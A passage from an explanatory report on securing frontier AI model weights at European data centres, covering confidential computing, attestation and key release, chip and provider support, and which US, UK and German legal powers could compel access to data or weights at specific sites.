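4. Nvidia's attestation service compares the reports with a list of known good values.
5. Alder's key server checks the result. If the software is the version Alder approved, the key server encrypts the key to the weights with the temporary public key and sends it.
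6. The protected area decrypts that key, then the weights, and passes the weights to the AI chips over an encrypted connection.

This deals with the attack that worried Alder in Docklands, in which a CoreWeave administrator could restart the server with altered software and wait for the key. The altered software would have a different fingerprint, so Alder's key server wouldn't send the key. An administrator who intercepted the message in step 5 couldn't use it without the private key.

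Alder also has to decide where to put its key server. The easiest choice is a key service sold by the host, but the host could then bypass the rules and decrypt the weights itself. An intruder who took over Alder's administrator account could also decrypt them by editing the rules. If Alder runs the key server on its own machine elsewhere, it avoids both problems but has to secure that machine and its connection to Europe. It could also run the key server inside the protected area, so the key never leaves, but this is harder to build.

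The program inside the protected area needs checking too, because it handles the decrypted weights. If the host wrote it, the host could hide a function that sends the weights out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that each party build the program from the same published code and compare the results. When someone finds a flaw in an old version, Alder must set its key server to reject that version, or an attacker could install it deliberately.

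### Which chips support it?

Nvidia's last three generations of AI chips, Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin, support confidential computing. But a frontier model needs a group of chips, so the connections between them also need protection.

| Chip | Where it is in Europe | Confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | CoreWeave at Crawley and in Docklands | Yes, as part of the Hopper generation |
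| Nvidia B200 | Telekom in Munich | Yes, with encrypted links between up to eight chips |
| Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 | Telekom in Munich, Google Cloud | Yes |
| Nvidia Grace Blackwell cabinets | Nscale at Sines, planned for CoreWeave in Lanarkshire | Unclear, as Nvidia's examples of Blackwell support don't include them |
| Nvidia Rubin cabinets | Planned for Sines from late 2027 | Yes, across all 72 chips in a cabinet |
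| Google TPU | Probably Waltham Cross | Unclear for outside tenants |

In late 2025, Google announced Private AI Compute, a service that processes personal data on TPUs with hardware protection. It is meant to keep users' data private from Google rather than to protect a tenant's weights.

### How much speed does it cost?

Nvidia tested a large open-weight model, Qwen3.5-397B, on a server with B300 chips. With confidential computing on, the server produced 1.0 to 7.5 per cent less text per second, depending on the number and length of simultaneous requests.

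Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found a similar performance loss on B200s when they configured the software well, about 1.5 per cent with the model on four chips and 3 per cent on eight. With standard software, the loss could reach 30 to 40 per cent.

Most of the avoidable slowdown comes from how the server sends instructions to the chips. Each instruction passes through an encrypted channel and takes about 12 millionths of a second longer. In one test, a step with 181 separate instructions took 2.4 times as long as without protection. When Asad and Grunseid bundled the instructions, the step took only 4 per cent longer.

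Loading the weights is slower too, because each chip can receive only about 10 gigabytes a second over its encrypted connection. If Alder divides its one-terabyte model among eight chips and they all load at once, that takes

1,000 gigabytes ÷ 8 chips ÷ 10 gigabytes per second = 12.5 seconds,

which hardly matters for a service that runs for days.

Nvidia and Confidential.ai both have an interest in confidential computing, but their results agree reasonably well. Neither company tested whether the protection works. Asad and Grunseid assumed that it does and measured only its overhead.

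### Who offers it in Europe?

Google has the clearest offer. In July 2026 it released confidential machines with RTX PRO 6000 chips in preview in all its cloud regions, according to *Google Cloud Expands Confidential Computing for AI Workloads Globally* (2026). Those regions include London and Belgium. Google also documents confidential machines with H100s, according to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026).

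These machines suit smaller models. An RTX PRO 6000 has 96 gigabytes of memory, so even eight of them hold only

8 × 96 gigabytes = 768 gigabytes,

too little for Alder's one-terabyte model. Alder could spread the model over several servers, but confidential computing on current Nvidia chips blocks the fastest way of moving data between servers.

It is unknown whether CoreWeave or T-Systems offers the feature in Europe. Both have chips that support it, and Nvidia promotes a version called Confidential Bare-Metal that would suit CoreWeave, which rents out whole servers. In this version, the AI developer itself operates and verifies the server, which is meant to prevent the infrastructure provider from accessing the protected area. Nvidia says neoclouds can use it but names neither company in its description.

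Amazon instead uses its own hardware, the Nitro system, which it designed to give its staff no access to customers' virtual machines. Amazon also promises this in its service terms, and the security company NCC Group has reviewed the design. Nitro could help protect Claude in Amazon's EU regions, but Anthropic would have to trust Amazon as both the host and the maker of the security hardware.

A few well-known companies rely on Nvidia's version. SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, uses it with Dell to protect model weights on customers' premises. Nvidia announced that Apple is extending its Private Cloud Compute service to Nvidia chips in Google Cloud, though to protect its users' data rather than model weights. Neither announcement names a European site.

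### How would Anthropic protect Claude?

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) outlines a way to protect Claude's weights even if an attacker takes over most of the server. Most of the software that answers requests stays outside the protected area, where engineers can change it often. A small program called the loader runs in a separate virtual machine, and only the loader gets the decryption key.

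The loader decrypts the weights and sends them to the AI chips. It runs only programs signed by Anthropic's build system, and the signature shows that several engineers have reviewed the code. An intruder elsewhere on the server could send requests to the loader but couldn't get the weights from it. Anthropic also considered adding a limit on outgoing data at this point.

The weak point is the connection between the loader and the chips. Not all AI chips fully supported confidential computing in 2025, and Anthropic wrote that the methods for sharing encrypted memory with them were not well established. In the meantime, the company would rely on its compute providers to secure the building and the hypervisor. A dishonest administrator who controlled the hypervisor might still reach the weights.

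Anthropic described the work as early research, and there is no public sign that it protects Claude this way in Belgium or in Amazon's EU regions. A forum post, *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, gave about a 70 per cent chance that OpenAI and Anthropic would both launch confidential services by mid-2027, which suggests that at least one of them had not yet done so.

### What happens when Gemini runs in a customer's building?

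Google lets some customers run Gemini in their own data centres through Google Distributed Cloud. The customer controls the doors and the power, as CoreWeave's landlords do, but it also has unlimited time alone with the servers. Google therefore takes a greater risk here than at Waltham Cross, where it controls the whole site.

SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that in August 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Flash and the more capable 2.5 Pro on Google Distributed Cloud, which uses Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips. The product supports confidential computing on the AI chips and the main processors. Nvidia emphasised that this protects customers' prompts and the data they use to adapt the model. The Paypers' *NVIDIA teams up with Google Cloud to bring AI reasoning to businesses* adds that model owners can guard against unauthorised access and tampering. This is the best public example of a developer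 placing a closed frontier model in someone else's building with such protection available.

One version is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to outside networks. A thief can't send the weights out over the internet, but Google also can't monitor the machines or switch the model off remotely. Google's key server in another country couldn't take part in step 5, so something on the customer's site would have to release the key. Google's and Nvidia's announcements don't explain who controls that part of the system.

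SC Media named five early customers: three Singaporean government agencies, the Japanese telecoms company KDDI, and Liquid C2, which works mainly in Africa. The neocloud Cirrascale also offers Gemini through Google Distributed Cloud, according to TechIntelPro's *Cirrascale Brings Gemini On Premises via Google Distributed Cloud*. Google could make a similar arrangement with a European host, which would put Gemini's weights in a data centre that Google doesn't run.

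### What can still go wrong?

Confidential computing replaces trust in the host with trust in the companies that make the hardware. Someone who stole the keys that sign attestation reports could forge a report and get Alder's key server to send the key to the weights to an ordinary machine. A flaw in the chip, or malicious code added before delivery, could have the same result. With confidential computing in Munich, Nvidia would check the servers as well as supply their chips and much of their software.

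Alder would also have to trust the manufacturer of the server's main processor, because Blackwell chips depend on that processor to isolate memory and verify code (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, 2026). An independent check of the attestation report can reduce the risk. Google Cloud customers, for example, can use a checking service from Intel, though Intel also makes some of the processors.

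The host's administrators can still shut the server down, change its network or copy the encrypted files. A thief might store those files for years, hoping to steal the key or find a weakness in the encryption.

In 2025 academic researchers found that someone with physical access to a server can weaken the protection confidential computing provides. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues note the same exclusion for commercial AI chips, including Blackwell. Confidential computing therefore reduces the risk from remote administrators, but the developer still depends on locked cages, cameras and vetting anyone who might touch the machine, including the landlord's technicians.

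### Which attackers could it stop?

RAND's five security levels from 2024 give a rough way to compare these arrangements. They run from level 1, which should stop amateurs, to level 5, which should hold against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND strongly recommends confidential computing at levels 4 and 5 where it is available. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list what it should include:

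- protection against physical attacks
- a key that the protected area generates and never releases
- audited and signed code

Current commercial chips don't meet the first of these conditions, because their makers exclude physical attacks from the threats the chips are designed to resist. A developer that rents servers in Europe would therefore struggle to reach level 4, however well it managed its keys.

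RAND hasn't rated these arrangements, so the levels below are estimates. They assume the rest of the security is good, because confidential computing can't make up for careless guards or a badly protected copy of the weights elsewhere.

| Arrangement | Easiest remaining way to the weights | Level it might reach |
|---|---|---|
| Rented server, host manages the key | One dishonest administrator at the host | 2 |
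| Rented server, developer manages the key | An administrator who reads memory while the model runs | 2, or 3 if the host controls its staff well |
| The same, with confidential computing | Physical tampering or a flaw in the hardware | 3 |
| Customer's own building, with confidential computing | A customer who takes the server apart | 3 against outsiders, less against the customer |

RAND hasn't replaced the 2024 levels for weights. Its July 2026 report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapts them to protect research know-how. The closest thing to an update for weights is the draft by Thiergart and colleagues of the SL5 Task Force, a separate non-profit. They describe a level 5 attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 experts with several years and up to $1 billion to spend.

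To resist that, the draft proposes keeping the weights on an isolated network with no outside connections and a physical cap on outgoing data. Such a network could serve a developer's own researchers, but a site that sells access to a model across Europe needs an internet connection. SecurityWeek reported in 2024 that RAND considered it infeasible at the time to protect internet-connected models from the most capable attackers.

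## Which governments can order access at each site?

American and British authorities can both order access at CoreWeave's UK sites and at Waltham Cross, and German authorities can do so in Munich. Telekom claims that only German jurisdiction applies to its Munich service, but the United States may also be able to reach the service's customer data. The laws behind these powers cover customer data more clearly than model weights, and no government is publicly known to have forced a developer or its host to hand over weights.

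### What can a government order?

A government can make three kinds of demand on a company. It can order the company to disclose customers' data, such as the questions an engineering firm typed into a model and the answers it got back. It can order the company to hand over a model's weights, which would let officials run the model themselves. It can also order the company to change or stop a service, which doesn't require officials to have a copy of the data or the weights.

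Which company a government orders to act depends on what the government wants. A cloud operator holds customers' data and may be able to read the weights. A landlord can't access either, but it can let people into the building or cut the power. The developer can hand over its own weights wherever the copies are stored, so a government with authority over the developer may not need to approach the data centre.

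| Order | United States | United Kingdom | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose customers' data | Warrant under the Stored Communications Act | Warrant under the Investigatory Powers Act, or a police production order | Seizure or production order in a criminal case |
| Hand over weights | The same warrant if the weights are a customer's files, otherwise a subpoena or an ordinary search warrant | Equipment interference warrant, or a police production order | The same seizure power, if the weights are evidence |
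| Change or stop a service | Export controls and other government directives | Limited today, but a Bill in Parliament would add to them | Orders under cybersecurity law |

### How far does the CLOUD Act reach?

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 lets American authorities obtain customers' files from a cloud company, normally with a warrant. In 2013 Microsoft refused to hand over emails stored in Dublin, arguing that the warrant didn't apply abroad. The dispute reached the Supreme Court, but Congress settled it in March 2018 by passing the CLOUD Act.

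The CLOUD Act added section 2713 to Title 18 of the U.S. Code. It requires a provider to disclose data within its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data are inside or outside the United States. *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (Swire, 2020) explains that this test replaces location as the deciding factor.

The Act doesn't define those words. Some American courts look for a legal right to obtain the data, while others look for the practical ability to do so. The difference matters most in a group of companies. An American parent usually has both the right and the ability to get files from a British subsidiary it owns outright. A subsidiary may have neither if it needs its parent's permission to get the data.

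Foreign companies aren't exempt from American warrants. Security Boulevard's *Surveillance Sans Frontiers, Thanks to the Internet* (2018) concludes that a warrant can reach files held by any cloud provider that is American or operates in the United States. The law-review article *Legal Access to the Global Cloud* argues that American law should treat providers equally wherever they are based. But an American court needs jurisdiction over the company, and the main dispute about Telekom is whether American courts have it.

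To get a warrant, investigators must convince a judge that the data probably contain evidence of a crime, so they can't use one just to acquire technology the government wants. A provider can ask the court to cancel an order that would make it break another country's law. The Act's special procedure for this is available only if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and the other country has a data agreement with the United States. Germany doesn't have such an agreement, though Britain does.

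American intelligence agencies have a separate power, section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which doesn't require a warrant for each target. They may target only foreigners outside the United States, so they could seek a European customer's prompts but not an American developer's weights. The two-year version Congress passed in April 2024 also covered many companies that merely have access to equipment that stores or carries communications, which could include a landlord such as Digital Realty.

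### Are model weights "communications"?

Congress wrote the 1986 Act for emails and files that people sent to a computer company. Whether the Act covers model weights depends on who stores them for whom. If Alder, the imaginary developer, kept its model on CoreWeave's machines at Crawley, an American prosecutor would have to establish three things.

1. CoreWeave is a "remote computing service", which means that it offers computer storage or processing to the public. It probably is, although a lawyer for Alder might argue that a contract negotiated with one AI developer isn't a service to the public.
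2. The weights are the contents of an electronic communication. The law's definition covers the transfer of data of any nature, and Alder sent the file to Crawley over a network.
3. CoreWeave holds the file for Alder only to store or process it. That describes an ordinary cloud contract. If Alder trained the model at Crawley and never uploaded it, the prosecutor could rely on wording that covers files made by processing data the customer sent.

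The prosecutor would have a good case on each point. Alder's best reply is that a law about communications shouldn't cover an industrial product that was never a message to anyone. No well-known ruling settles whether such a law covers model weights.

Alder might want the Act to apply, because it also generally forbids a cloud company to give a customer's files to the government voluntarily. CoreWeave would have to wait for a valid order. But officials don't have to tell the customer about a warrant, and a judge can forbid CoreWeave to mention it.

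Section 2713 doesn't cover Gemini's weights on Google's own machines, because Google isn't its own customer and the weights therefore aren't "information pertaining to a customer". But a grand jury can still subpoena a company's own records, and American courts have long ordered companies within their jurisdiction to produce such records from abroad. Google could also hand the weights over voluntarily. Since Google is both developer and host, nobody could get the weights from the host without the developer knowing.

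Claude on Google Cloud falls between these cases. Anthropic is a separate company whose weights Google holds, which resembles Alder's position at Crawley. But Google also uses those weights to sell a service to other people, so it doesn't hold them only to store or process them for Anthropic. A court might therefore decide that the 1986 Act doesn't apply, leaving prosecutors to use a subpoena.

Two copyright rulings suggest that British and German judges may treat model weights differently, though neither case was about government access. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that the weights of Stability AI's image model weren't an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it, because they didn't store those pictures. A week later a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised.

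### What can British authorities order today?

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 applies more readily to model weights than the American law does. Its definition of a communication includes "data of any description", which would cover a model file being sent to Crawley. Its definition of a telecommunications operator is broad enough to include cloud companies, including foreign ones with customers in Britain.

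The authorities wouldn't have to class the weights as a communication, because an equipment interference warrant lets them get into a computer to obtain communications "or any other information". They can also require a telecommunications operator to help. A minister issues warrants for the intelligence agencies and a senior officer issues them for the police, and an independent judicial commissioner normally has to approve both. The police must be investigating a serious crime, while the agencies can also act for national security.

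Police can also get an ordinary search warrant or ask a judge to order someone to hand over confidential business records. Scotland has its own criminal procedure, so police would follow different rules in Lanarkshire than in Crawley.

The US–UK data access agreement, in force since October 2022, lets each country's authorities send orders directly to the other's cloud companies. It covers "computer data stored or processed for a user", which fits Alder's weights at CoreWeave. But the CLOUD Act doesn't allow orders under such agreements to target Americans or companies incorporated in the United States. British police could therefore use the agreement to obtain a London suspect's prompts from Google, but not to obtain Anthropic's model. American agencies face a similar restriction on targeting people in Britain.

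By October 2024, British agencies had made more than 20,000 requests under the UK-US Data Access Agreement, and American agencies only a few dozen. Britain can still use its own warrants on machines in Crawley, and the United States can still serve orders on CoreWeave under the CLOUD Act.

### What would the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill add?

Britain has less power to make a data centre change or stop its operations. The government classed data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, as Raconteur's *New cyber security and resilience bill sets sights on ransomware* notes, but this didn't give ministers the power to issue orders. According to a UK government factsheet on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, ministers currently can't direct companies to act against a hostile state's cyberattack.

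The Bill would change that, but it wasn't law at the end of November 2026. MPs considered the House of Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to return to the Bill on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). *Regulating data centres*, by the law firm Gowling WLG, explains that even after the Bill passes, its duties would start only through further legislation.

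The Bill would make the communications regulator Ofcom responsible for data centres with at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment, according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. The threshold would be 10 megawatts if a company uses the site only for its own computing. Foreign operators would be included if they provide the service in Britain. According to Business Quarter, companies would have to report a serious incident within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72.

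Part 4 of the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* (2025) matters more for control. As introduced in November 2025, it lets a minister give directions to regulated companies when a threat to network and information systems puts national security at risk. An amendment proposed by Baroness Lloyd of Effra in August 2026, in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), refers more broadly to "particular circumstances involving a risk to national security interests".

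It is uncertain how much a minister could demand. In February the Liberal Democrat MP David Chadwick moved an amendment to let directions require a company to "remove, disable or modify hardware, software or other facilities", according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 43* (2026). He presumably thought the original wording didn't make this clear. In August the government considered a ban on buying from risky vendors, according to Woollacott's *UK gov floats new essential services measures in Cyber Security and Resilience* (2026).

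Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reported that some British peers called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems. Mondaq reported that the government resisted a "kill switch" amendment from Lord Clement-Jones, replying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off".

On 19 October the UK government proposed its own AI amendment. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it was meant to help officials find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Commentators disagree about its reach. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models. On her reading, a developer could count as a critical supplier if a British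 data centre used its model.

The security entrepreneur Jack Miller reads it much more narrowly. He says in *Cyber security* that it lets the government gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When an MP asked for an example, the minister said he might have to write to her. Even Smith's broader reading describes inspection and testing, not a power to take a copy of the weights.

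Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, British ministers can also block a deal or attach conditions to it if it gives somebody control of a sensitive company or asset. An asset can be information with commercial value, so the Act could apply to a sale of model weights used in Britain. It could certainly apply if the Chinese owner of Global Switch, the Docklands landlord, sold the company, and ministers might then set conditions on who can enter the buildings. They couldn't use the Act to demand weights when there is no deal.

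The government can also encourage operators to share information without ordering them to. In October 2026 it introduced the Data Centre Covenant, which offers "strategic" data centres faster grid connections if they pass five tests. One test includes sharing information with the government and the National Cyber Security Centre, according to Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026). An operator can refuse, but it may wait longer for a grid connection.

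### Who would receive the order at CoreWeave's UK sites?

American authorities would serve the order on CoreWeave, the parent company in the United States. CoreWeave can presumably obtain files from any subsidiary that runs its British machines, so the CLOUD Act covers customer data at Crawley or in Docklands. It probably also covers a developer's weights, since they are content that a customer has stored. If the developer alone has the decryption key, CoreWeave can hand over only the encrypted file.

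It is less clear whether a court could make CoreWeave read the weights from memory while the model runs. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write software that would help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the FBI withdrew after getting into the phone another way, so no higher court decided how much work a company must do. An American government that wanted Alder's model could much more easily order Alder to hand it over.

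British authorities would also serve orders on CoreWeave, directly or through a British subsidiary. Police who wanted the physical machines would need Digital Realty, Global Switch or DataVita to let them in.

Under the Bill, both the landlord, as a data-centre operator, and CoreWeave, as a cloud provider, could receive directions. All three sites are probably well above 1 megawatt.

China also has some legal influence in Docklands, as long as Shagang still controls the landlord, Global Switch. Chinese law requires the country's citizens and organisations to support state intelligence work, so Beijing could give Shagang orders, but it couldn't obtain CoreWeave's logins that way.

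### Who would receive the order at Waltham Cross?

Google would receive every government order for access at Waltham Cross, whatever the order sought. American authorities would serve Google's headquarters in California, using the CLOUD Act for customers' data and a subpoena or search warrant for Gemini's weights. They could do the same if the Waltham Cross site didn't exist, so hosting Gemini in Britain adds little to American power over it.

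Having the weights at Waltham Cross may add a good deal to British power, because a British official can get a warrant for equipment inside the country and ask Google to help. If the weights were only in Iowa, the official would have to persuade an American company to send them to Britain. Google couldn't claim that someone else has the encryption keys. Police could seize the servers without Google's help, but they couldn't read the weights without the keys.

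Google might then receive conflicting orders. The US government could forbid it to give a frontier model to a foreign government, for example through export controls, while Britain threatened to penalize it for refusing. The data access agreement wouldn't help, because it covers data held for users and Google isn't a user of its own service.

The Bill's rules on data centres would apply to the site whether or not Google uses it only for itself, because Epoch AI's estimate of 88 megawatts is far above both thresholds. The rules for cloud computing could also apply to it. According to Mondaq, Microsoft wants Parliament to exclude data centres covered by both from one set of rules so that operators don't have the same duties twice.

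### Does only German law apply in Munich?

Telekom claims the services are "subject exclusively to German jurisdiction", heise online reported. German authorities do have the most direct power. Under sections 94 and 95 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, investigators can seize objects that may be evidence and require the holder to hand them over, normally with a judge's order. The Federal Constitutional Court has accepted that this covers data. Prosecutors therefore need to show only that weights may matter as evidence in a case, not that they are communications.

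German authorities would serve orders on T-Systems, which administers the machines, and perhaps on Polarise to get into the building. Germany's intelligence services can also make telecoms companies help with interception, but those laws mainly concern messages in transit.

German cybersecurity law, which Parliament expanded in November 2025, allows authorities to order changes to a service. The Federal Office for Information Security can order important companies to correct security failings. The interior ministry can forbid operators of critical facilities to use components from a manufacturer it considers a risk. The Munich site's 12 megawatts is well above the 3.5-megawatt threshold that German rules have used for critical data centres, so T-Systems or Polarise could receive such an order. In theory, an order could even cover Nvidia's chips.

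Since August 2026, EU rules on electronic evidence have let a judge in another member state, such as France, directly order a cloud company in Germany to produce data, so "exclusively German" is wrong even within the European Union. The judge should normally first approach the customer who controls the data, but can go straight to T-Systems if approaching the customer would harm the investigation.

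The question of American jurisdiction is less clear-cut. In an opinion for the German interior ministry that became public in late 2025, legal scholars at the University of Cologne concluded that American authorities have extensive access to data in European data centres controlled by American companies. They also thought that a purely European company could have to comply if it did enough business in the United States. Telekom does a great deal of business there through T-Mobile US.

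The US Justice Department took a narrower view in its 2019 white paper on the CLOUD Act, saying that the Act didn't give American courts jurisdiction over any additional companies and that a foreign provider's exposure depends on its own contacts with the United States. The Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *Daimler v. Bauman* also favours Telekom. The court held that people couldn't sue the German carmaker in California over events in Argentina just because it had an American subsidiary.

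A federal prosecutor might succeed where a private plaintiff in California failed. *Daimler* concerned the constitutional limits on states, and the Supreme Court held in June 2025 that the limits on the federal government are looser. The prosecutor would have to pursue Telekom itself, because T-Mobile US is only a subsidiary and has no known right to T-Systems' files in Munich.

European law gives Telekom grounds to refuse an American court order. EU data-protection law restricts the transfer of personal data in response to a foreign court order unless an international agreement covers the order. The EU's Data Act has a similar rule for other data that cloud companies hold in the Union, which would include model weights. An American judge should take these rules into account but could still fine Telekom for refusing.

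Nvidia's role creates a different problem for the claim, because a US order to Nvidia could damage the Munich service without any American official needing access to a German server. The US government could restrict Nvidia's exports, including software updates and support, and American export rules can still apply to American technology after it has left the country. The government could also order Nvidia to disclose data, but only data that Nvidia has or controls, and there is no public evidence that it has any from Munich.

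Telekom's claim reasonably describes who runs the machines and which courts would normally deal with them, but it is too strong if read as a promise that no foreign government can demand anything. It also can't cover the closed models in T-Systems' catalogue, because T-Systems forwards requests for those models to Microsoft or Google, and American authorities can order either company to hand over whatever data it keeps.

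A government would gain little today by ordering access to model weights in Munich, because it can already download the American models known to be on Telekom's machines, which are open-weight.

### Has any government demanded weights?

No publicly known order has forced a developer or cloud company to hand a frontier model's weights to a government. The closest American examples involve deleting models. In 2021 the photo-app company Everalbum agreed to delete face-recognition models trained on its customers' pictures to settle a case with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency. The US directive to Anthropic in June 2026 restricted who could use two models, but Anthropic kept the weights.

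An order could exist without the public knowing. American judges can forbid a cloud company from telling its customer about a warrant, and the Investigatory Powers Act makes it an offence to reveal many British warrants. The new British directions could also be secret. A minister would normally lay them before Parliament, but *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, a summary of the government's plans by the British technology trade association techUK, notes that this wouldn't apply if publication created a national security risk.

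In early 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to customers' encrypted backups. The public learned of the order through a leak to the *Washington Post*, and the government wouldn't confirm that it existed. A tribunal later refused to keep the basic facts of Apple's legal challenge secret.

Company reports also don't settle whether any government has demanded a model's weights. Google publishes the number of government requests it receives for users' information, but an order for Gemini's weights isn't a request about a user and might not be counted. If prosecutors had demanded weights in an ordinary criminal case, the developer would probably have fought the demand and it would have become public, but an intelligence agency's demand could stay secret for years.
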